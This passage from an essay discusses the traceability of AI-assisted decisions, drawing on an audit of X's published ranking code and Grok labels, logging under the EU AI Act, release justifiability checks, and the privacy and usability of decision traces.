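Old code can also mislead an auditor. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to parameters that the release doesn't define, all in code from 2023 that the current pipeline no longer reaches. The early releases multiplied the scores of paying verified authors by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. Those boosts don't run in the 2025 release, so an auditor who only searched the files could accuse X of a practice it had apparently stopped. But the ranking model still uses an author's verification status as an input,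 which may raise or lower the score by an unknown amount.

Bekavac and Mayer conclude that the components that decide what users see belong to the two least inspectable classes. This slightly overstates their results, because the weights, which can reverse the order of two posts, are in class II. They audited published code, so they can't say which features X actually runs. They also did not analyse the rewritten code that X published separately in January 2026.

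The audit supports the argument that traceability is a property of the whole system. Although much of the code around the models was public, the models were hidden, and auditors couldn't reconstruct an outcome. People who examine an open-weight model have the reverse problem, because they can see the model but not the system around it.

Publishing more of the system wouldn't entirely solve this. If X released Grok's weights and prompts, an auditor could use Grok to relabel an old post, but the new label might differ from the original. X stores one label per post and reuses it, so the auditor would need the stored label to explain what happened to that post. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to non-public data from very large platforms. It doesn't mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in it that rules out access to the code. They suggest asking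 for the values used in production, the definitions of the labels and a sample of stored labels.

### Recommendations to a military commander

Outside auditors have to work with what X publishes, but an army that buys a decision-support system can make records a condition of purchase. NATO lists "explainability and traceability" among its principles for responsible use of AI. The US Responsible AI Toolkit, a questionnaire that refers to the Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, asks whether a project's requirements cover documentation, access to data and access for auditing the model. It also asks whether buyer and supplier have agreed who is accountable if the system goes wrong in use, and whether they have budgeted for traceability.

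Those are sensible questions to ask before signing a contract, because a supplier has little reason to add records afterwards. Even if the supplier answers "yes" to each, the records may not be usable.

Suppose a system recommends a northern route for a convoy, and the commander approves it at 06:10. A patrol saw at 06:00 that a bridge on the route was damaged, but its report didn't reach the database until 06:20. The database needs to record when the report arrived as well as when the patrol saw the damage, because an investigator who has only the time of the observation will conclude that the system or the commander ignored a warning.

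It also needs whatever the commander saw, because a staff officer may have shortened the recommendation and dropped a sentence about the age of the bridge data. The rule-based system that the team at the U.S. Army War College proposed could trace its recommendation to particular rules and facts, but that trace would not cover the staff officer's summary.

Secrecy makes this harder, since a commander may not have clearance to know who supplied a report. The system could show the commander the report's age and reliability rating, and keep the identity of the source for investigators with the right clearance. The commander would then have to trust the rating without being able to check it.

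### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The high-risk category includes many systems for hiring and credit scoring, and some safety components. According to Ojewale and colleagues, the logs should let regulators verify that a system operated as intended and met its obligations. The factory's assistant probably wouldn't be covered unless it served as a safety component in something like a public water supply. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it doesn't cover the convoy example.

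Companies don't yet have to comply with the duties for high-risk systems. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Article 12 requires logging, and a provider can comply without explaining any particular output. A log that satisfies a regulator might show that the assistant ran at 09:14 with a certain version of the model, but leave most of the investigator's questions about pump 14 unanswered.

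### A record is not a justification

An organisation can keep a perfect record of a bad decision. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) separates three questions that people often treat as one: where something came from, how the recorded things relate to each other, and whether the evidence available at the time justified the decision. Only a check on the third question can stop a decision from going ahead.

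Azarang applies this to the release of AI systems rather than to single answers. A release is justifiable if it meets four conditions:

- The software that the organisation deploys is the software that it tested.
- Everything else that affects the system's behaviour is also the same, including the model version, instructions, tools and retrieval settings.
- The test results come from that configuration, not from an earlier one.
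- Someone entitled to approve that configuration did so, in the right order relative to the evidence.

Suppose the factory tests its assistant in May and approves it, and in June the provider replaces the model without changing its name. An accurate log would record both events, but the factory would still be using a system that nobody had tested.

A check could catch this if the log recorded a hash of the configuration's contents instead of its name or version number, because the hash would no longer match. Some differences between testing and use, such as the name of the environment, are harmless, so the organisation has to specify in advance which parts must match.

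In the case that prompted Azarang's study, a release passed its automated checks even though the field identifying the tested system was empty in all 14 test records. To see how common the problem might be, Azarang examined the documentation of 47 platforms for delivering software or running AI models and agents. None of it described recording a hash of the full configuration by default. Of the 27 platforms for models and agents, 16 recorded numbered versions by default, and only 8 recorded who approved a deployment and when, compared with 13 of the 20 platforms for ordinary software delivery.

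A second study examined 30 public software projects, half of them chosen because they used tools that link a release to signed evidence of how it was built. Outsiders could verify that link for only 5 of these 15 projects. The link was missing in 2, and the other 8 were impossible to judge, in 7 cases because the public release contained source code but no finished program to check.

These figures need some caution. Azarang is the paper's only author, language models did the grading, and the survey covers what vendors document, which may differ from what their products do. The 30 projects also provide no direct evidence about AI configurations. The finding that no platform records a full hash is easier to trust than the exact counts, because one counterexample would refute it and Azarang lists the pages to check.

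Defenders of traceability can accept the objection, because Azarang's checks need the kind of records that a traceable system keeps. But although the checks can show that an approval came after a test, they can't show that the approver read the results. The factory's release could meet all four conditions even though the sensor on pump 14 is loose. Somebody would also have to substantiate the advice itself by finding out whether the sensor's reading is reliable.

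### An excuse for opaque models

If traceability is a property of the whole system, a developer might claim to have achieved it by recording everything except how the model produced its output. On X, an auditor with full access to the logs could see that Grok labelled a post as spam and that a filter then removed it, but not why Grok applied the label, which is what the post's author wants to know.

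Bekavac and Mayer find that this part of X has become harder to inspect. X's 2023 release showed the architecture of the classifiers that made such decisions, but not their weights. For Grok's labels, the newer release shows only the names and the code that uses them. X now has more public code overall, so the number of published lines is a misleading measure of how easy this part is to inspect.

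Singh and colleagues describe decision provenance as a complement to research on models, because it shows investigators where to look more closely. That justification holds only if someone can examine the model. When a trace ends at a model that nobody can examine, and the outcome matters, the better response is to change the system. The factory could have ordinary software compare 7.8 with 7 and use the model only to word the notice. A trace helps the factory decide whether to make this change because it shows which decisions depend on the model.

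Spam has no such simple rule. A platform that uses a language model to detect spam could at least publish the definition and error rate of each label. Bekavac and Mayer recommend something similar.

### Privacy, storage and secrets

A record that is useful to an auditor can also harm the person it describes. According to the X audit, Grok can label a post as politically left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label has no effect on recommendations, and nothing in the release contradicts this. But the code can also log how many posts of each kind a person saw, alongside their user ID, though this is off by default. An auditor could use this log to test whether the timeline favours one side, but somebody else could use it to infer a user's politics. Bekavac and Mayer consider the labelling close to processing sensitive personal data under European privacy law.

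How much storage a trace needs depends heavily on the kind of system. Ranking 1,700 candidates by 15 probabilities each produces 25,500 numbers, or about 100 kilobytes at four bytes per number. A platform that assembled 100 million timelines a day would need about 10 terabytes a day for these numbers alone. It could keep one timeline in a thousand, which would take only 10 gigabytes a day and be plenty for studying averages. But if someone complained about a particular timeline, the platform would almost never have a record of it. A factory that orders a few repairs a day can keep everything.

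Singh and colleagues distinguish two ways of collecting records. Developers can write logging into each application, but this captures only what they thought of in advance. The operating system can instead record every flow of data between applications, which misses less but produces very large records that are hard to interpret. Neither method captures a planner's reasons, which someone has to write down.

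To protect trade secrets, Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a company publish a signed reference to a record without revealing its contents. The model provider could show the factory that a safety evaluation exists and that nobody has changed it since a certain date. The factory still couldn't tell whether the evaluation was any good, so this works best if an independent auditor can read it.

Full openness isn't always desirable either. If X published the exact thresholds of its spam filters, spammers would stay just below them. But outsiders who can't see a record also can't tell whether the company has a good reason to withhold it.

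Logging can also harm employees. A log of every approval shows how many seconds the planner spent on each one, and a manager could use those times to rank staff. Ojewale and colleagues argue that access to the logs should itself be recorded, which would at least reveal such use afterwards.

### Whether people read the trace

A trace helps a planner only if the planner looks at it. If a factory planner receives 40 recommendations every morning and approves them all in four minutes, each one gets six seconds. That is enough time to notice that a recommendation has sources, but not to open them. The sources might then do harm by making the advice look already checked.

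Singh and colleagues expect provenance records to become too complex for many of their intended users, and suggest offering different views of the same records, including charts and plain-language queries. A regulator may want technical detail that would be useless to an ordinary user, who may only want to know which companies were involved. Ojewale and colleagues call for studies of how developers, auditors and regulators use audit trails, and for field experiments on whether people behave differently when a trail exists.

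The factory could run its own small experiment. It would mix some deliberately wrong recommendations into a training exercise and show them to planners with no trace, with a full trace, or with only the deciding fact, such as "7.8 mm/s, sensor last inspected 14 months ago". It would then compare the share of wrong recommendations that planners approve in each case. If they approve 40% without a trace and 55% with a full one, the full trace is harmful, however accurate it is. In that case, the factory should still keep the full record for investigators but show planners something else.
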